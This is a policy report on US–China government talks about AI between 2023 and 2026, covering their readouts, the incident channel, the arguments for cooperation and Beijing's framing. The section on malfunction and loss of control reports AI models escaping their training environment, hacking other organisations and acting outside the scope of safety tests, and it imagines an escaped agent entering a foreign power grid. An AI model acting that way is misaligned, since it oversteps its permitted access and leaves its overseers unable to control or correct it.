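# Whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI, and why Beijing may not see it as a divisive issue

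## Government talks on AI between the United States and China since 2023

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the two governments compete hard over the technology. They have also discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1 and unofficial meetings between experts Track 2. The official talks began under President Joe Biden and lapsed after a single formal meeting. They resumed in 2026, when President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to a government-to-government AI Dialogue and an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident.

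Most of what the public knows about these talks comes from readouts, the meeting summaries that each government publishes separately. The two readouts can differ in wording and sometimes in substance. More than once since 2023, one government has announced something on AI that the other did not mention.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens that meeting to "setting up the table". The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. In their readouts, the United States called the discussion "candid and constructive" and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both governments signalled that they wanted to continue.

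The two governments sent delegations suited to different conversations. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Four other bodies supported it: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies.

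Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as another way to support the overall relationship, much as climate talks had been, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. It infers this from who attended, and a ministry may have more routine reasons for choosing which department to send. But the readouts also support this interpretation. The American one placed communication on AI risk under "responsibly managing competition", while the Chinese one stressed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

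The American delegation also raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs takes this as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese delegation objected to American export controls, which limit the sale or rental of technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI worldwide, with standards based on "broad consensus". The United States did not endorse that role for the UN, and it avoided firm terms such as "rules" and "standards".

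The two governments made their only substantive statement on AI of the Biden years in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in person for the last time, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need to "maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, the two countries' leaders had never before formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

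The commitment covers only one decision about one class of weapon, and it leaves "human control" undefined. A system that warns of an incoming missile, or recommends a response to a commander who has minutes to choose, would not clearly breach it. It also gives neither government a way to check on the other. It does show that the two presidents could agree to a limit on military AI while their officials were arguing over chips.

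### The gap

The two governments at one point agreed to hold a second round of talks, which Geopolitechs covered in an earlier article, but it did not take place. Many observers expected a new dialogue on AI safety after Trump returned to office in January 2025, but his administration remained lukewarm. Its dealings with Beijing on AI centred on chips and computing power.

Trump and Xi held their first in-person meeting of Trump's second term in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, alongside the APEC summit. Xi said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. The readouts dealt mainly with trade, and the American side did not acknowledge that AI had come up, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter said Xi's remark might mean that China wanted to revive the Geneva dialogue. Xi also told the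 APEC leaders that AI would be on the agenda when China hosted them in Shenzhen in 2026.

A few weeks earlier, the two governments had set out their positions at a session of the UN Security Council. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, called for a global consensus on governing AI, human control over it at all times, and cooperation to keep it from terrorists and criminals. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control. The two governments differed little on the danger of misuse, but they disagreed over who should govern AI. For Washington, an advantage of a bilateral dialogue is that the two sides can leave that question aside.

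### Beijing, May 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The visit also produced the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", under which the two governments have since grouped most of their agreements.

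On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement when Geopolitechs wrote about the visit, so the American position has to be taken from interviews. Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had talked about guardrails and that these were hard for competitors to agree on, but added that "we want to have some guardrails".

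Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups. He cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of a sudden jump in the power of American models, and described China as substantially behind but very advanced.

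The leaders had thus agreed to talk without saying when, through which agencies or about what. Their upcoming meetings put some pressure on them to settle these details. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described the Beijing summit as probably the first of four meetings between Trump and Xi that year, with the others expected in Washington, in Shenzhen and at the G20 summit in December. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. The agenda was to include the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the race to build them.

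### New York, September 2026

Those talks took place in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads for Beijing on trade with the United States. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News, in *Bessent* (2026), quoted the reasoning that the countries ranked first and second in AI should move "from opaque to more transparency". At the time, Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. A duty to notify would not require either country to slow development, so it was easy for this administration to propose.

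The Chinese accounts gave less detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, mentioned AI in its headline but did not specify what the officials had said about it. Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong told the press that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had first held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, but the New York dialogue was the first held alongside the trade talks, which were then in their eighth round.

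Diplomats and national security officials ran the AI talks in 2024, but by 2026 they had passed to the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier, who were also negotiating tariffs. Both have easier access to their presidents than the Geneva delegations did, and both can bargain over other issues, including the export controls that China complained about in Geneva.

### Washington, September 2026

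Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. He told Trump that the two governments could keep talking about AI's dangers and advantages and could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as translated in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with a short passage setting up the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese text followed on 26 September. Xinhua's English version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and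 understandings* (2026), is a numbered list in which AI is item seven, between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo.

The two passages run to three sentences each and match closely. They differ as follows.

| | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Standing of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
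| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The United States and China use different names for the same dialogue. The American title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which the Trump administration has used as its official name for AI in general since September 2026 because Trump dislikes the older term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human beings, but the American title does not limit the talks to such future systems. It is less certain that the two leaders agreed on the term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue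 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that they had, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi accepted the term in conversation and Beijing saw no reason to adopt it in print. Whether they agreed makes no practical difference, but the claim that they did rests on the White House's account alone.

The difference between "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one matters even less. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text, but a November meeting fits the Chinese text and the ordinary sense of the American one. It matters more that both texts contain a promise of a "next exchange". That implies an earlier one, probably the weekend in New York, which the Commerce Ministry had just called the first.

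Neither passage names the agencies that would take part, sets an agenda or gives a schedule beyond the one meeting. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that nobody had said what each government would tell the other. So far the texts promise only a "communication channel", though some commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The channel is separate from a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". Xinhua lists that memorandum outside the eight points, with no reference to AI.

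ABC News, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the smaller steps were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability depend less on the rapport between the two leaders.

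Within days, each government had made clear how little it had conceded, and each could still describe the dialogue in the terms it had used in 2024. Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was close to the position in the Security Council speech a year before. A reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether a bilateral mechanism meant that China had moved towards the American model. *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (Global Times, 2026) reports his answer that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that the dialogue with Washington was "an inherent element" of building a stable relationship. Geopolitechs had seen a similar purpose behind the Chinese delegation in Geneva.

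### Shenzhen, November 2026

Seven weeks later, the incident channel was still a plan. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), published on 11 November, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that the United States would make super intelligence a focus of its consultations with China at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He hoped to build a channel for notifying risks and to exchange norms for testing large models. The following day, EconoTimes's *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as under development, and said it was intended for serious incidents involving each country's own models. The exchange on testing does not appear in the September texts.

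Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports warm opening remarks, in which Xi spoke of the right way for two major countries to get along, and Trump of Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers. But three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious issues such as AI and export controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy. In September, in written comments that ABC News printed, Chen had called it significant that the two sides would continue the dialogue, and had described the notification mechanism as a precedent that other countries might follow. The two judgements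 are compatible, but his remark to Ng gives some reason to doubt that AI is the natural place for the two countries to begin.

Bessent made the result on AI public the next day, when he told CNBC in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving more than one version of the commitment. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

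The three versions promise different things. The first would require a person to take part in every decision, down to a drone's choice of a single target. The last would require a person only when a government starts a large operation, which would restrict little, since no government is known to want a machine to start its wars. The word "involved" is also vague, since a commander who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved. All three versions go further than the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons.

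The Reuters report relies on Bessent and quotes no Chinese official, so for now the commitment is only an American account of what Xi accepted. The account is believable because Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in 2025 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi had accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. But the two governments have no agreed wording, only words from an interview, and a government needs to know what another has promised in order to hold it to that promise.

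Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the agreement and would not affect it. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of taking up the subject there, and afterwards he spoke of what the two presidents had agreed. He did not mention a separate session of officials either time. The two governments may have held one quietly, or may count the consultations around the summit as the exchange they had promised.

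Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists only trade issues for that meeting: tariff cuts on some 30 billion dollars of goods, and the fate of a truce that, according to Ng, expires on 10 January 2027. The G20 is an unlikely place to take up AI, since the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology, as Stan reported in September.

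## The case for cooperating now on a few shared dangers

In September the two governments promised to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", but they did not name any. Many experts who support the AI Dialogue advise keeping the list of risks short. They argue that a few dangers threaten both countries no matter which one built the model, that neither government can prevent these dangers alone, and that the two can act on them without trusting each other in general.

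Shortly before the Beijing summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made this argument in a written interview, Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Terrorists and criminals could use AI against either country, he said, and the two countries that build the most advanced systems are the best placed to respond. Doing so "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". In the same week, Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called for guardrails against "misuse cases that neither government can contain alone" in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). He rejects any grand bargain to end the competition.

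Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, asks for even less. A week before Xi came to Washington, she said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She said Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". The September texts arguably did that, since both governments listed AI's risks as a subject for talks.

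Two scholars at Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, make a similar case from the Chinese side. Sun suggests in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the two countries could come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the challenge is "not whether to cooperate but where".

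*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives an example of agreement without trust. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, each government already had reasons to keep people in charge. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither needed to trust the other, because neither wanted to break the pledge. For the same reason, the pledge may not have changed what either did.

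Xiao sorts AI's dangers into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, following the International AI Safety Report. She thinks the two governments may find it easiest to show goodwill on systemic risks, which include lost jobs and harm to children. But the shared-danger argument hardly applies to these risks, because each government can retrain its own workers and protect its own children. Alongside misuse and malfunction, advocates of cooperation more often cite the danger that one country will mistake an accident for an attack, which Xiao also describes.

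### Misuse by non-state actors

Xiao sees misuse as "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". Neither government wants criminals to shut down hospitals or terrorists to make a pathogen. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) warns that one person might do such things with a model, or a combination of models, from "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi".

American safeguards cover only American models. If those models refuse to help with an attack, the attacker can try a Chinese one. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for this practice of seeking out the least restrictive model that either country offers. If one country tightens the safeguards on its own models, attackers may switch to the other country's, leaving the first country's hospitals and power grid about as exposed as before.

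Knight and Singer cite American government tests in which R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. The tests covered only one Chinese company and came from a government that competes with China, so they are weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

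China also depends on American safeguards. American companies build the strongest models, and Beijing has no authority over them. A criminal who wants the best help attacking a Chinese bank may well turn to an American model.

Common rules would not remove the problem, because many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, then run and modify them. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all Chinese models are open-weight. Users can change these models without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safety controls in place, a problem MacCarthy and Schonander call technically unsolved. A shared standard would therefore help most with models that companies run on their own servers or have yet to release.

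Singer points out that some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, would have to be worldwide, but he thinks the United States and China would have to lay the foundation.

### Malfunction and loss of control

A model can also cause harm that nobody intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

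Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, lists several smaller failures from the summer of 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's models escaped their training environment, then attacked the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Anthropic later found that its models had broken into three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests.

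Hugging Face could not have protected itself by making its own models safer, because OpenAI had built the ones that attacked it. The American and Chinese governments face the same difficulty because neither country's testing rules bind the other's companies, such as Google and Moonshot.

Ordinary errors in one country's AI models can also harm the other. MacCarthy and Schonander include defective code and mistaken recommendations among the shared risks because these could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. ABC News reports that Chinese models have become more popular with American companies, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to theirs in China. The United States may therefore have more reason to worry about the reliability of Chinese models than China has to worry about American ones.

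The case for helping a rival here is that safety depends on knowledge nobody yet has. Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Singer's at Carnegie, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

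It can be hard to tell in advance which techniques strike that balance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety technology is frequently dual-use, meaning the recipient can also use it for other purposes. Tests of whether an AI model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are a particular problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that they involve sensitive national security information that could leak to the other side.

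Xiao draws a lesson about cooperation from the Hugging Face incident, because an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the escaped agent. But anyone can download an open model, so using it did not depend on contact between governments, and the incident is better evidence that open models are useful than that official talks are.

Loss of control also differs from terrorism because it would be caused by companies that both governments want to succeed. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, agreed that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. But both also value AI as a means of competing, which in her view makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The analysts who spoke to ABC News also disagreed about how likely such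 a catastrophe is.

### An accident mistaken for an attack

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and enters a Chinese power company's network. To the Chinese engineers, this looks like an American intelligence operation. Chinese officials ask Washington about it and do not believe the denial, though nobody in Washington knows anything about the intrusion.

Xiao warns that an AI system could raise a false alarm or take an unintended action that the other country mistakes for deliberate hostility. Governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to tell a failure from an attack, and could retaliate over an accident. The summer's incidents make this easier to believe, because Anthropic learned only afterwards what its models had done and could not have warned anyone before then.

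Better safeguards in the United States would make such accidents rarer, but Chinese officials would still need information from the American side to interpret the ones that happened. Chan expects emergency channels to help the two governments work out who was responsible for an incident. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, likewise report that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

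The claim that cooperation needs no trust is weakest here. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident, and China-US Focus observes that AI's complexity and opacity make intentions hard to verify. A warning is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything and includes technical details the victim can check.

### Why each country's choice depends on the other's

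An example with invented numbers shows how safety arbitrage affects each government's decision. Suppose a country must spend 1 unit to guard its models, and a successful attack would do 10 units of damage to each country. The chance of an attack is 5 percent if both countries guard their models, but 30 percent if either doesn't, because attackers will use the unguarded models.

If neither country adopts safeguards, each faces a 30 percent risk of losing 10 to attacks, an expected loss of 3. If both adopt them, each gives up 1 for the safeguards and the risk falls to 5 percent, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. A country that adopts them alone gives up 1 and still faces the 30 percent risk, so its expected loss is 4.

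| Expected cost to a country | The other country guards | The other country does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| It guards its models | 1.5 | 4 |
| It does not guard its models | 3 | 3 |

Each country should guard its models only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other will do the same. If *p* is that chance, the expected loss from guarding is 1.5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2.5*p*. This is less than 3, the loss from not guarding, whenever *p* is above 0.4. Below that level, both countries can remain stuck at a loss of 3, although both would prefer 1.5.

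Talks can raise that confidence. Sheehan writes that without information about the other country's tests and guardrails, leaders will assume it is neglecting safety in a reckless race. He considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary", but in his experience a dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is evidence of what it might do, though not a guarantee. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also expect talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

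In the example, neither government has a reason to lie about whether it will guard its models. A country that leaves its models unguarded loses 3 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by tricking the other into guarding. Rivalry can change this. Suppose that safeguards slow a country's companies, so that a country guarding alone loses 1 more and its rival gains 1. Each country should then guard only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. A government that does not intend to guard also gains by promising to. Much of the case for cooperation therefore depends on how much safety measures slow a country's companies.

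The example also assumes that guarding alone achieves nothing. If it cut the chance of an attack from 30 to 18 percent, a country that guarded alone would face a cost of 2.8, compared with 3 if neither guarded, and each country should guard whatever the other did. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" fits this second version better. He expects each government to reduce risks for its own security "regardless of what the other does", and values talks mainly because they improve both sides' methods and awareness. Which version is more realistic depends on how easily attackers can switch models.

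### What the two countries' documents have in common

Cooperation is easier if the two sides mean the same things by "danger" and "safety". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do by comparing 44 policy and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages.

The American documents included Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and technical reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese documents included regulations, technical standards, Communist Party documents, white papers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and two proposals for an AI law. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public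 and companies.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and went through them line by line, labelling passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. They adapted their labels from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. This yielded 430 quotations, 241 from Chinese documents and 189 from American ones. Two of the researchers then independently rated how much the Chinese and American material overlapped on each topic, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" that there was some overlap but key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

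| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that are hard to interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
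| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps mostly concern the quality of AI products, which each country can regulate on its own. The case for cooperating on shared dangers depends more on "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate. Here Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong agreement about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although American documents mentioned these more often. One Chinese standards committee referred to chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference in a later draft. Both countries' documents covered AI's use in hacking and stressed preventing the theft of a model's parameters. The researchers found some concern in China about autonomous models that copy themselves or escape human control,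 but much more discussion of them in the United States.

Even where the topics matched, the two countries could have different concerns. Under Biden's order, the question was whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested whether models would discuss hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The American test concerns what a user could do with the model's help, while the Chinese test concerns what the model may say, so a model could pass one and fail the other.

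Another weakness of the comparison is that about 85 percent of the American quotations came from the executive branch, while nearly half of the Chinese ones came from companies. To some extent, then, the researchers compared the Biden administration with Chinese business. Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, and the Chinese standards have also changed. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently different people applied the labels.

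Similar wording does not prove that officials enforce a rule, rank a danger as high as their counterparts do, or would make sacrifices to reduce it. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable, but they recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Bessent described much the same agenda in May 2026.

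### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The Geneva talks of 2024 achieved little, so advocates of new talks have to explain why these would achieve more. They point above all to the hacking ability of new models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this "the turning point" in the movement to restart the talks. They had made the same case in May in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026).

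Singer also cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says the two models found weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Chinese open models had come to the American frontier. If companies in both countries can build models that find such weaknesses, each country has more to fear from the other's safeguards failing.

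In the numerical example, if the harm an attack would do to each country rises from 10 to 20 and nothing else changes, each needs to be only 20 percent sure that the other will guard its models, down from 40 percent. More dangerous models can therefore make cooperation worthwhile even if the two governments trust each other no more than before.

The second change Singer names is that Chinese laboratories have begun to test models for extreme risks, so concern about these risks "is no longer one-sided". Xiao sees change in both governments. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, and in July Xi gave one of the four parts of a major speech to AI safety.

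But the new hacking ability also gave the United States a reason to keep its defences to itself. Through Project Glasswing, the first large effort to defend against this shared danger, Anthropic gave some organisations access to Mythos to help them repair their software. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander do not ask Washington to reverse this exclusion, and would limit the talks to matters such as methods of testing.

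Starting early may also be worthwhile even if the first results are small. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser during the Geneva talks, argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (January 2026) that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on grave risks. RAND studied earlier attempts to share nuclear safety technology and found that previous contact had helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union. A lack of contact had made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. If AI follows the same pattern, officials who meet now will find it easier to work together when they have something specific to share.

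## Why Beijing may treat AI as common ground

Beijing may treat AI governance differently from Taiwan, as something China and the United States can work on together while they quarrel over other issues. A war over Taiwan would badly hurt both countries, but that shared danger has not stopped Taiwan from being their most bitter dispute. This distinction is an inference from how Chinese leaders and state media speak. Chinese officials have called AI a field for cooperation and Taiwan a possible cause of conflict, but they do not appear to have compared the two directly.

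Among Chinese scholars, Xiao Qian comes closest to stating the idea outright. Her *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) describes AI safety as "one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible". But she was urging both governments to act, and a scholar's advice is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders already think.

### AI and Taiwan in the Chinese readouts

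The best official evidence comes from the White House talks of 24 September, because Xi discussed AI and Taiwan one after the other. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he said that the two countries compete in AI but "have even more reasons to cooperate", and that they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He then called China's position on reunification and territorial integrity "clear-cut" and asked the United States to handle Taiwan "with caution". Xinhua also reported the AI remarks in a separate story, which Guangming Daily's website ran as *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

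The May readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), fits the idea less well. It quotes Xi calling Taiwan "the most important issue" between the two countries and warning of "clashes and even conflicts". Xi also proposed more cooperation in trade, health, agriculture, tourism, law enforcement and contacts between the two peoples. AI appears neither as a source of conflict nor as an area for cooperation, though the ministry announced the AI talks five days later. The omission is odd if Beijing already saw AI as a showpiece of cooperation, but perhaps the two sides had not yet settled what they could say about it.

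In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists AI, Taiwan, advanced semiconductors and export controls among "the hardest questions" that the new US-China Board of Trade will probably avoid. But Liu's list concerns trade in the technology, not talks about its dangers. If Beijing does treat AI as common ground, it can only do so on AI governance, since the two governments openly fight over chips and models.

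### Who speaks for China

Chinese statements on AI cooperation vary in authority. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects many from experts and notes that their views are not government policy, though they help shape the debate in China. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, publishes some foreign policy commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng. One of these, published in English as *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), is more authoritative than a scholar's article. Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* calls it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of where AI belongs in the US-China relationship.

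| Speaker | Standing | Position on AI and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | President | The two countries have more reasons to cooperate, and people must keep control of AI |
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Two "leading AI powers" need to work together |
| Xie Feng | Ambassador to the United States | The two should "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off" |
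| Zhong Sheng | Pen name of the People's Daily | AI can be a "new frontier" for cooperation if Washington drops its restrictions |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | The two should cooperate on catastrophic risks |
| Cui Tiankai | Former ambassador to the United States | There is "a growing need" for cooperation |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Foreign policy think tank | Only China and the United States can lead the world to effective governance |
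| Cai Cuihong | Deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University | Cooperation should be reciprocal, limited to high risks and open to other countries |

The officials all favour cooperation but say little about what it would involve. Most of the detail comes from people who cannot commit the government. Cai proposes exchanges on incident reporting, methods for testing models, and ways to detect deepfakes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two governments should name the departments responsible and agree on which incidents they must report.

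Fu Ying spoke at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 and Cui at a defence forum in Beijing in September, as ABC News reported. Former officials of their rank seldom contradict policy at such events, so their remarks at least show that the subject is safe to discuss in Beijing.

### A place in "constructive strategic stability"

The May summit's phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" came partly from the United States. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February 2026 and the word "constructive" came later.

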